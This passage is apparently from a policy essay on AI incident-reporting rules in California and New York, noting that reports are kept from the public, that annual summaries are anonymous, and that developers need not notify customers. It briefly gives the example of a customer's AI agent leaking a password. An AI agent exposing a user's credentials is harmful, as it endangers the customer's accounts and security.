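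A report to the government doesn't necessarily reach the people who need to act. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Their agencies may pass reports to other authorities, but the annual summaries they publish, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York, are anonymous. Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed report could help other attackers, but a customer whose agent has leaked a password needs to know that day. Neither state's incident-reporting rule requires the developer to tell its customers.
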